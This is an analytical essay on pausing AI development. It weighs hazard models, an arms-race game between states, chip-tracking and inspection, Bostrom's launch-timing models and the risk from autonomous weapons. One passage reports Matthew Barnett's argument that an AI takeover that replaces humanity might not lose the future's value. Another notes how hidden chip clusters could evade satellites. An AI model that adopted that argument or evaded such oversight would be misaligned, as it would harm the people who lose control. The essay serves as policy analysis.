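hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e<sup>−S</sup>

Here F is the capability of the best model, h(F) is the state hazard of a model with that capability, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of progress, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>.

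If safety research teaches nobody anything and the number of chips never changes, a pause can only raise the risk. A company that pauses for a year and then carries on as before eventually makes the same progress, so its step hazard is the same. But the world spends an extra year with the company's last model before the pause. If that model's hazard is 1 per cent a month, the extra year adds 0.12 to H.

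Gan then assumes that the company's stock of chips doubles every six months, whether or not it pauses. After a year's pause it has four times as many chips, which in this model makes research twice as fast, so it spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. In Gan's main scenario, getting through all the levels takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to H while the company waits, because its first model is fairly safe, and lowers it by 0.201 afterwards. The chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, to about 70 per cent, even though nobody learns anything during the pause. If the pause begins later, a more dangerous model stays in use while the company waits. A pause that begins at month 12.8 leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, and a later one raises it.

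The faster climb that lowers the risk here is the overhang that opponents of a pause fear. It looks harmless because of the step-hazard assumption, under which a company that advances twice as fast faces twice the monthly danger for half as many months. Gan acknowledges that the faster climb could add risk if danger rose more than in proportion to speed, for example because testers couldn't keep up. A treaty that froze the world's stock of chips would prevent the overhang but would also remove the benefit of the faster climb, so the pause would lower the risk only through what researchers learned during it.

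Safety researchers might learn a lot during a pause. Ignoring growth in chips, a month's delay lowers the risk if mA is greater than w, where m is the safety knowledge gained that month, A is the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of standing still. Gan sets m at 0.086. At the start, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.117. Near the end, the current AI model is already dangerous and little hazard remains to be reduced, so from month 15.9 a delay does more harm than good. If the company pauses for 12 months at the start, moves its research chips to safety work, and afterwards advances no faster than it would have without the pause, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent.

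The model also gives a rough measure of the objection that researchers need stronger AI systems to study. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the passage, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of what researchers learn early also goes out of date along the way, the best time moves to month 9.2, and waiting until then cuts the chance of catastrophe by 48 points instead of 45. In this scenario, the objection only justifies pausing later.

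All these figures follow from assumptions, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose m to match the same group's guess that careful regulation would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent, so the model is no evidence that safety research works. Gan also assumes that the company obeys the rules, that regulators can tell safety research from other research, and that the danger ends once AI outperforms the experts. The model represents competition from rivals only as a deadline, which is its biggest departure from the real argument about a pause.

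### Would a rival stop too?

If one country paused alone, its companies could secretly rent chips abroad, its least cautious researchers could work for foreign laboratories, and other governments would welcome them. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* summarises Leicht's related argument that politicians would probably pass a "second best" pause that was worse than nothing. In Leicht's view, one country would adopt it alone, for reasons that had little to do with extinction, and without essential parts such as export controls. Sanders's data centre bill partly fits this description, though it does restrict chip exports.

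Leicht also thinks AI is going fairly well, with little overhang, several competing developers, and democracies in control of the chip supply. He argues that a pause would replace these good conditions with unpredictable ones. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that the point of a pause is to improve the conditions. In the comments, Leicht accepts this as fair but doubts that the industry's present companies and finances would survive a pause.

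Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds a rival country six months behind the leader. The rival gets about four-fifths of its early progress by copying the leader's ideas. It has less to copy as it closes the gap, so it needs 12 months to catch up if the leader pauses. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts it to 29 per cent, nearly as low as the 27 per cent under a joint pause, but the rival would overtake if the leader paused alone for longer.

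A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7 per cent if the danger ends everywhere once the first country gets through the dangerous period. If the rival still has to get through that period itself, with safety research that Gan assumes is half as productive, the pause barely helps and the risk is 79 per cent.

An invented example shows why it is hard to agree on a joint pause. Two states can each build superintelligence or halt. If both halt, each gets 0. If one builds alone, it gets 10 and the other loses 5. If both build, each gets 2. If either builds, both also suffer an expected loss of X from a possible catastrophe. The table shows state A's payoffs.

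| | The other state halts | The other state builds |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0 | −5 − X |
| A builds | 10 − X | 2 − X |

If the other state builds, A always does better by building too, because 2 − X is 7 more than −5 − X. If the other state halts, A gains by building alone as long as X is less than 10. So both states build when X is below 10. If X is less than 2, both do better than if they had halted together. If X is between 2 and 10, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. With X at 6, for instance, each ends up with −4 when both could have had 0.

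When X is above 10, neither state wants to build if it expects the other to halt, so mutual halting is stable. But mutual building is stable too, because a state that halts alone loses the race and still faces the catastrophe. Even a well-founded fear of extinction may therefore not end the race, since each state also has to believe that the other will stop. If X is 12, A should halt only if it thinks the other state is more than 78 per cent likely to halt. That threshold falls to just over one in three if X is 24.

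The inspectors' job would depend on X. If X is between 2 and 10, each side would gain by breaking a promise to halt, so inspectors have to remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose that whenever they catch a cheat, the other state starts building too, and the cheat gets 2 − X instead of 10 − X. With X at 6, a state gains nothing on average by cheating if inspectors catch at least half of all attempts. If X is above 10, neither state would want to cheat once the other has stopped, so inspectors only have to show each side that the other has stopped.

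*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this game, in which one state may be ahead of the other. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. The model sets the value of winning safely at 1 and measures the harm from losing control, C, on the same scale. When two equal states compete in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the invented example with X above 10. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced.

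If the technology is twice as uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from racing when speed matters less to the outcome. They also fall if the loser keeps some of the benefits. A lead can make it harder to get both states to pause. If one state would win 88 per cent of the time when both behaved alike, then for C between roughly 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it.

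Extinction would surely cost a state more than nine times what it could gain by winning, so on these numbers a government that took the danger seriously would stop. But Roussel and colleagues' model makes pausing more attractive than it would be in reality, because a state that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then certain to be safe. This describes a very careful developer better than a state that has given up the technology, and it assumes that a pause works. They also assume that both states know C, and admit that different beliefs about it could change the result. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

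They argue that governments are coming to see the cost as higher, and cite polls, scientists' statements and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since 2023. But the game depends on what leaders believe, and the polls measure what voters fear. When Trump refused to slow down in September 2026, he was acting like a player who thinks the cost is low or expects the other side to race.

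A pause agreement could also become harder to enforce over time. In Gan's model of two countries, chips accumulate during a joint pause, so a country that cheated would need 12 months to catch up if it began at the start, 8.6 if it waited a year and 5.7 if it waited two. Inspectors would have less time to catch it, so monitoring would have to be more intensive and more expensive. With Gan's illustrative figures, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends this to 31.8 months, still far short of the decades that MIRI wants to be ready for.

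### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could track new chips fairly easily because so few factories can make them. Only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If tracking failed, governments could stop chip production.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The research institute Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A data centre with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A 12-metre container can hold 100 chips. If the owner is trying to hide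 them, even 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

MIRI's draft treaty would put any group of more than 16 chips under monitoring, but satellites can find only groups hundreds of times larger. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s, each running at its peak of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would reach the treaty's limit for a single training run in 12 days. To find groups that small, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informers and spies.

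Research on algorithms is even harder to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of the new techniques in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier for inspectors to find. Scher also guesses that a criminal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If AI systems did the research, inspectors might have no staff to interview, and anyone could copy the systems.

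Nobody could verify that a model no longer exists. In *The Closing Window* (2026), MIRI researcher Peter Barnett points out that the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A company may need 10,000 chips or more to train a model but only a few to run it. If governments waited until after someone had trained a dangerous model, they would have to police the everyday use of chips as well as training. Barnett therefore wants them to build the means of enforcement now, even if they don't yet want a halt. This is the best answer to people who think a pause would be premature, because tracking chips costs far less than stopping AI.

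### Surveillance and permanence

Scher lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with a ban on research, and some are unpleasant. Inspectors might monitor researchers' work computers, run sting operations, reward informers and offer their families asylum, or use lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Nearly all of these measures would fall on the small group of specialists who can do the research.

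Opponents of a pause worry about what would happen if chips and algorithms kept improving. On Joe Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing power, 10<sup>24</sup> operations might one day be enough to train an AI as capable as a person, and that many cost only about $1 million in 2023. If the price kept falling, governments would have to monitor ordinary people to enforce a ban on training such systems. Nick Bostrom once imagined a world where everyone had to wear a tag with cameras and microphones that sent recordings to the authorities. Any country that broke the ban could become enormously rich, so opponents doubt that anything less than a world government could enforce it. That government could become a permanent tyranny, which also counts as an existential catastrophe, so a ban could replace one existential risk with another.

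Supporters reply that governments would give up on a pause before they built such a state, and that large data centres are currently no harder to control than nuclear material, which democracies control without watching everyone. These are good replies for the next several years. Over decades, though, a ban fails if governments would sooner abandon it than enforce it, and Yudkowsky and Soares need theirs to last until researchers solve the problem of controlling AI. MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips.

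A pause could also last longer than anyone intended. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear power stations. By contrast, biologists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on combining DNA from different species, once they had agreed on rules for laboratories. A pause on AI would probably drag on as Germany's did if companies had to prove their models safe before it ended, since nobody knows how to do that. Each extra year would also add to the overhang and make governments more afraid to lift the pause. Governments could prevent this by setting an end date, but developers would then know when to have their chips ready.

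## How long a delay could the risk justify?

A pause that made AI safer would also delay any good that advanced AI might do. How long a delay is justified depends on whose lives people count. In 2003, Nick Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live and concluded that safety was worth almost any delay. In 2026, he counted only people alive today and found that launching sooner could make sense, even with a substantial chance that the launch would kill everyone.

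### Counting everyone who might ever live

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people the stars could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second's delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Even that loss is only a fraction of what an existential catastrophe would destroy, so it is a weaker argument for haste than it first appears.

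Suppose a good future would last T years and be about equally valuable throughout. A delay of d years loses d/T of its value, and cutting the risk of catastrophe by Δ saves roughly Δ of it. The delay is worthwhile as long as d is less than Δ × T. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if T is one billion and Δ is one percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years. Bostrom's figure is "over 10 million years".

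This conclusion is for utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible. It makes the large assumptions that future people count as much as living ones, however distant they are, that it is good to create happy people as well as to help those who exist, and that the future will be vast. If humanity would die out in 10,000 years anyway, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of only 100 years. Bostrom thinks the argument can still work if the future is discounted somewhat, but even a small discount shortens the justified delay. If the value of a life fell by 1 per cent for each year it lay in the future, a steady population's whole future would be worth about 100 years of the present, and a percentage point would justify a delay of one year.

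Longtermists, who think the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions, accept something like these assumptions. But even they should not wait for millions of years, because something else could destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the risk of launching advanced AI against these other dangers. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would add no more to the chance of success than the other dangers would take away. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while other existential dangers amount to 0.1 per cent a year. Humanity should then wait about 22 years, until the risk from AI is about 1 per cent. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble, and worried that selfish actors would accept more.

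### Counting only people now alive

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then terrible for the people it kills but no loss to people who never come into existence. Bostrom argued in 2003 that anyone who holds this view must weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

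The simplest calculation compares deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 60 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would need to cut the risk by 0.075 points. The table applies the same calculation to some of the delays that companies and campaigners have discussed.

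| Delay | Cut in risk needed if AI would prevent every death | Cut needed if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Anthropic's delay to its next model) | 0.09 points | 0.009 points |
| 90 days (the longest wait in Amodei's proposed law) | 0.18 points | 0.018 points |
| One year | 0.75 points | 0.075 points |
| Ten years | 7.5 points | 0.75 points |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and expects AI to abolish death should reject any delay longer than about seven years, even one certain to remove the danger. At MIRI's estimate of more than 90 per cent, the same calculation could justify a delay of decades, provided the extra time made AI much safer, which opponents of a pause dispute.

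Counting deaths is crude, because most people who die this year are old. If AI cured their illnesses and they lived an average of ten more years before dying of something else, a year's delay would lose 600 million years of life. Extinction would destroy 320 billion, assuming that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, so the break-even point falls to about 0.19 percentage points. If AI stopped ageing altogether, old and young alike would have centuries to lose, and the break-even point would return to 0.75.

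AI might also make life better without making it longer. If everyone's remaining 40 years became twice as good, they would be worth 80 ordinary years, and a year's delay would lose one of them. To break even, the delay would need to cut the risk by about 1.25 percentage points. Advanced AI might also kill people without killing everyone, for example in wars or accidents. For every million such deaths a year, the required cut would fall by about 0.01 points. Discounting the future usually favours delay, because most of the extra years of life lie far ahead, but it can favour speed if life after AI would be much better.

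### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) builds a series of models on this way of counting. Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, because everyone now alive will eventually die. Campaigners often compare it to Russian roulette.

His first model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

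(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

In reality people could also wait for better safety methods. In the second model, the risk p falls at a steady rate r while people go on dying at a rate m<sub>0</sub> of 1/40 a year. After a successful launch, the death rate falls to m<sub>1</sub>, which is 1/1,400. Life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when

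p = (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>0</sub> + r)

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and p is about 19 per cent. Under this model, it is then best to launch even with an almost one-in-five chance of killing everyone. If safety work halves the risk each year, p is about 3 per cent. The table gives the best waiting times for different starting risks. It corrects one entry, the wait of 31.4 years, which a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found was wrong after rebuilding the model.

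| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

The justified delay is short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done. It is often short when safety work is very slow, because waiting achieves little while people keep dying. A long delay makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate speed.

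This model favours short delays in large part because it simplifies the death rate, which makes waiting look more harmful than it is. A constant rate of 1/40 gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it means that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, or 200 million, more than three times the real number. With the real rate of 0.75 per cent, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of the eight months in the table. The true answer is probably a little shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age.

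Bostrom then adjusts for discounting, quality of life and risk aversion. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years before these adjustments. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lengthens it to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it drops to 6.7, and a moderate dislike of gambling with one's remaining years raises it to 8.4. The results are much less stable when safety progress is slow. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the same adjustments take the best wait from zero to 29.1 years, back to zero, and then to 4.4 years.

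### Why a late pause might be worth more

Bostrom's best-known recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a model in which safety work speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. He assumes that the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25 per cent for the next year, at 5 or 10 per cent for the five years after that, and at 2 per cent from then on. The best pause is then usually a few months or a few years. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent and 5 years for a starting risk of 95 per cent.

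Many of the best pauses in this model last 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumes that safety work slows down. These results depend on the assumption that most of the useful learning happens early in a late pause, and the model provides no evidence for it. The advice to hurry beforehand depends on the same assumption. In one scenario, where the system would arrive in ten years by default and the starting risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years before the default date.

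He also considers safety tests, which a risky system usually fails and a safe one usually passes. Developers who can run them should decide when to launch as the results come in instead of fixing a date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. The tests help only if the developers are willing to act on bad results.

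Some people have more to gain from an early launch than others. A sick 85-year-old may not live through a five-year pause, whereas a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom therefore thinks that the old, the ill and the poor should generally prefer an earlier date, and that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should move faster. A medical breakthrough would favour a longer delay. If people were confident that ageing would soon slow by 90 per cent without superintelligence, they could wait 50 years at a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait carries today.

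### How a pause could go wrong

Bostrom says that his models do not imply support for any particular policy, partly because no one can just choose a launch date. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several are the familiar worries about rivals, overhang, surveillance and permanence, but others concern politics. People might see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one when it mattered. If campaigners' warnings go unheeded and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. An exemption for national security could move the work into the armed forces, where fewer outsiders would see it. A pause could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another, and the campaign itself could radicalise some supporters or drive the industry to play down the danger.

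Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but leads now last only months. A government moratorium could last longer and involves more of the dangers on his list. A worldwide prohibition might avoid a military exemption, but it would leave no place where development could continue if the ban outlived its purpose. Bostrom suggests this might happen because leaders could keep putting off a launch, as a person who means to swim but dreads the cold water can put it off minute by minute.

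A critic on LessWrong replied that most of these describe failed pauses, which a campaigner would also oppose. That is fair for work that moves abroad or treaties on which states cheat, but less so for lost credibility, because a campaign can lose credibility without ever getting its pause.

### What the living care about

The strongest replies object to counting only the living, and only the length and quality of their lives. On LessWrong, where Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He raised the consent argument too, saying that the comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's own wishes and hands the decision to a planner.

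Another critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people thousands of years from now.

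A reader rebuilt Bostrom's second model and supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is eight months, which gives them an expected 1,120 years of life. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years, when the risk is about 6 per cent rather than the almost 19 per cent it is after eight months. In every scenario in Bostrom's table, the same sacrifice justifies a wait of at least four years. The case for hurrying is therefore fragile, because people only slightly less selfish than the model assumes would accept a much longer delay.

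One commenter compared Bostrom's gamble with a plan to kill 97 per cent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Both give the same life expectancy, and almost everybody would find the killing monstrous, even though it would leave survivors who could rebuild and a failed gamble would not. Bostrom answered that life expectancy rises at any risk below 97 per cent, but that this does not make such a risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting technology advance.

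Other readers questioned the payoffs, arguing that superintelligence might lengthen only the lives of the rich, or leave most people permanently at the mercy of whoever controls it, which could be worse than death. They also argued that people might live longer without superintelligence, through research on ageing or by preserving the dying at low temperatures. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a slower pace, though he doubts many people would choose to be frozen. He did not estimate how likely such progress is without superintelligence, and his case for speed depends on it being unlikely.

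### Would AI successors count?

Longtermists usually assume that an AI takeover would destroy the value of the future. Matthew Barnett (not MIRI's Peter Barnett), who co-wrote the complaint about unfalsifiable stories of doom, disputes this. He argues that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, could then build a civilisation. If the minds in that civilisation could flourish, a utilitarian who gives no special weight to species should count their well-being too. He concludes that the standard case for delay rests on a preference for human over AI successors, which is not strictly utilitarian. He accepts that a utilitarian could still favour delay on the grounds that AI systems would not be conscious, or would suffer terribly, but says few people argue for those claims in any detail.

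Barnett regards the deaths of people alive when a catastrophe happens as a disaster, but delay would harm them too. In his example, a ten-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2 to 1 per cent, which saves an expected 1 per cent of the world's population. At 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3 per cent of the population, would die because of the pause if AI could have prevented all those deaths. He agrees that delay makes sense for someone who thinks the risk is above 50 per cent.

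Critics have answered that people can judge a civilisation only by their own values, and that future humans will share far more of those values than an AI that has seized power would. Barnett replies that each generation is replaced by successors who differ from it, and that the AI systems people actually build will have learned from human culture. The critics' answer is stronger if a takeover happens because training went wrong, since the AI would then have failed to absorb what its makers tried to teach it.

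Let v be the value of an AI civilisation that has replaced humanity, as a fraction of the value of a future that people guide. A takeover then destroys 1 − v of the future's value, and on the assumptions behind Bostrom's 2003 figure, reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million × (1 − v) years. If v is 0.99, that is still 100,000 years. The longtermist case for delay therefore disappears only if the AI civilisation would be worth at least as much as the human alternative, on average, so Barnett has to show more than that AI minds might matter morally. He thinks the evidence gives no reason to expect either civilisation to be better. But even under that uncertainty there is a reason to wait that doesn't depend on preferring the human species, because people who keep control could still choose to create flourishing AI minds later, whereas a takeover could not be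 undone.

### Where the two ways of counting part

Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is 20 per cent and each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk by 2 points, the second by 1.8 and the tenth by just under 0.8. People who count only the living, and expect AI to prevent every death, should stop waiting after ten years, when another year would cut the risk by less than 0.75 points. By then the risk is 7 per cent. If they expect AI to prevent a tenth of deaths, they should wait about 32 years. A longtermist who puts other existential dangers at 0.01 points a year should wait 51 years, until the risk is below 0.1 per cent.

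All of them agree on the first ten years of delay, so they could support a short pause without settling whether unborn people count. Their agreement depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If each year removed only a hundredth of the risk, the first year would cut it by 0.2 percentage points. The longtermist would still wait, but people who expect AI to abolish death would want to launch at once.

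Better evidence about AI would not end the disagreement over delays longer than a decade, because the two sides could accept the same estimates and still want different dates. A ban lasting decades therefore needs either a very high estimate of the risk, like MIRI's, or a public willing to give up some of its own prospects for people who do not yet exist.

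## Are autonomous weapons an existential risk?

A ban on autonomous weapons would require people to give up much less than a halt to AI, because it would not hold up uses such as medical research. Most supporters of the ban say little about extinction or future generations, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an exception. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, wrote its fullest existential case, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020), for effective altruists, people who try to work out where money and effort do the most good. He had the impression that many of them thought the issue unimportant. Aguirre argues that swarms of small armed drones would be a new weapon of mass destruction, that autonomous weapons would make a great war more likely, and that a treaty would be good practice for governing more powerful AI.

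He sorts the weapons by what they attack: people, crewed vehicles and bases, or other machines. FLI mainly wants to prohibit the ones that attack people. That choice fits his argument about swarms much better than his argument about war.

### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

An army with guns and tanks needs more soldiers to kill more people. Aguirre calls something a weapon of mass destruction if one person can use it to kill many others with very little support, and a swarm of drones fits that definition. Each drone would be a tiny aircraft carrying a bullet and smartphone components, and he thinks factories could make them for $100 apiece. If half of them kill somebody and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, so killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones and $40 million.

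A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and Aguirre uses an estimate that a 100-kiloton one would kill 200,000 people in downtown San Francisco. The swarm would therefore cost about as much per death and far less to develop. He thinks it could fit in a 12-metre shipping container, with each drone taking up about as much space as a drinks can.

Drones can also target particular people, and they leave buildings standing. A decent commander could use that selectivity to spare children and the wounded. But Aguirre expects these features to make mass killing more tempting, because an attacker could persuade himself that his chosen victims deserved it, and could then occupy an undamaged city.

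This is a frightening weapon, but killing 100,000 people is not an existential catastrophe, or even a global one. The table extends Aguirre's arithmetic to a tenth of the world's people, a common threshold for a global catastrophe, and to everyone. The last column uses a price of $500 per drone.

| Deaths | Drones needed | Containers | Cost at $100 a drone | Cost at $500 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
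| 100,000 | 200,000 | 1 | $40 million | $200 million |
| 800 million | 1.6 billion | 8,000 | $320 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 8 billion | 16 billion | 80,000 | $3.2 trillion | $16 trillion |

A rich state could spend $320 billion over several years, and the largest container ships can carry more than 8,000 of these containers, so cost and shipping alone don't rule out a global catastrophe. The other barriers are more serious.

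### What stands between a swarm and a global catastrophe

The most detailed objections came from a commenter under Aguirre's post who had already written a sceptical piece on the subject. The commenter argued that $100 drones could fly only about 100 metres. In Paris, with about 20,000 people per square kilometre, roughly 600 people live within 100 metres of any given container. To have even 100,000 people within reach, the drones would need a range of about 1.3 kilometres, and they would have to kill every one of them. Consumer drones that could fly a kilometre or more cost at least several hundred dollars, and a weapon would also have to carry explosives and a computer.

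The commenter also pointed out that people would fight back or hide. Drones that attacked at once would be loud, and word would spread by phone. At 20 km/h they would need half an hour to travel 10 km, and by then most people would be indoors. Their batteries would soon run out. If such attacks became common, cities could cover their pavements, install devices that shoot drones down, or launch drones of their own.

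Some of these objections are weaker now than when they were made. The commenter thought it significant that nobody was publicly developing such weapons, and that no terrorist group could produce hundreds of thousands of them. Since then, both sides in the war in Ukraine have built small explosive drones by the million, at a few hundred dollars each, and flown them for many kilometres, though people still steer most of them. The point about terrorists probably holds, but a state could now overcome the problems of range and manufacture.

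Defences are much more likely to prevent a global catastrophe than a single massacre. A surprise attack on one crowded square could kill thousands before anyone understood what was happening. To kill 800 million people, an attacker would have to surprise thousands of cities on the same day, or keep killing after people had taken shelter and armies had started shooting at the drones. Aguirre thinks the weapons will improve, and speculates that a suitcase could hold ten million gnat-sized drones carrying poison. Defences would improve too, though nobody knows which would improve faster.

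Lack of motive may be the largest barrier to anyone using autonomous weapons to cause human extinction. Swarms are tempting because they can select their targets, which makes them an odd choice for someone who wants to kill everybody. A government that wants a neighbour's land, or hates one ethnic group, has reason to stop once it has got what it wanted. Genocide is among the worst things people do, but it leaves most of humanity alive.

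Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke also doubt that swarms will be a global catastrophic risk in the near term. They think production limits and cost make swarms uncompetitive with the means of mass destruction that states already have. This judgement covers only the near term, and cheaper drones weaken it, but it still suggests that the case for treating swarms as an existential risk in their own right is poor.

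### Wars that nobody chose

Aguirre's better argument is about escalation. Commanders want predictable weapons, but in a fight between machines an enemy can exploit predictable ones, so each side has a reason to make its own weapons unpredictable. That makes a clash at machine speed harder to foresee as well as harder to stop, and a military that slowed its weapons to allow time to reconsider would be at a disadvantage.

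He has other reasons to expect more wars. A leader who risks no soldiers may attack more readily. Assassination becomes easier when the killer needs neither skill nor courage and may never be caught. Weak states could threaten strong ones, because a new kind of weapon that improves as fast as software would cancel much of the advantage great powers have built up over decades.

Aguirre thinks a nuclear war would kill one to seven billion people in the first year. The estimates he cites put the chance of such a war over the next few decades at between 0.5 and 20 per cent. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth of its current level, the increase would be between 0.05 and 2 percentage points, or between 500,000 and 140 million expected deaths.

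Against this he sets the soldiers whom machines would replace. Let D be the number of soldiers who would otherwise die in a war, N the number of people who would die if it became nuclear, and d the increase in the chance of that happening. Using machines costs more lives than it saves when

d × N > D

If autonomous weapons would save 50,000 lives and a nuclear war would kill two billion people, the weapons do more harm than good once they raise the chance of nuclear war by more than one in 40,000.

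The commenter accepted the arithmetic but disputed the inputs. About 87,000 people were dying each year in wars involving states. If automation prevented a quarter of those deaths, it would save about 650,000 lives over three decades, more than the bottom of Aguirre's range. The commenter thought the true figure was nearer the bottom of that range and that a tenth was too pessimistic.

The commenter's changes may not be enough. If the chance of nuclear war is 3 per cent and it would kill two billion people, the expected toll is 60 million, and raising that toll by just over 1 per cent would cancel the 650,000 lives saved. The increase in risk needed for autonomous weapons to do net harm reaches 13 per cent only at the bottom of both ranges. The calculation shows that a small effect would matter, but it can't settle the argument, because nobody can measure a weapon's effect on the chance of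 nuclear war to within one per cent.

The commenter also objects that autonomous weapons could make escalation less likely, because leaders go to war over national interests and may feel less pressure to retaliate when the first losses are machines. There is some support for this in Donald Trump's response when Iran shot down an unmanned American aircraft in 2019. He called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion. But that was a single aircraft and Trump had time to think, whereas Aguirre is worried about machines that return fire before a president hears about the attack.

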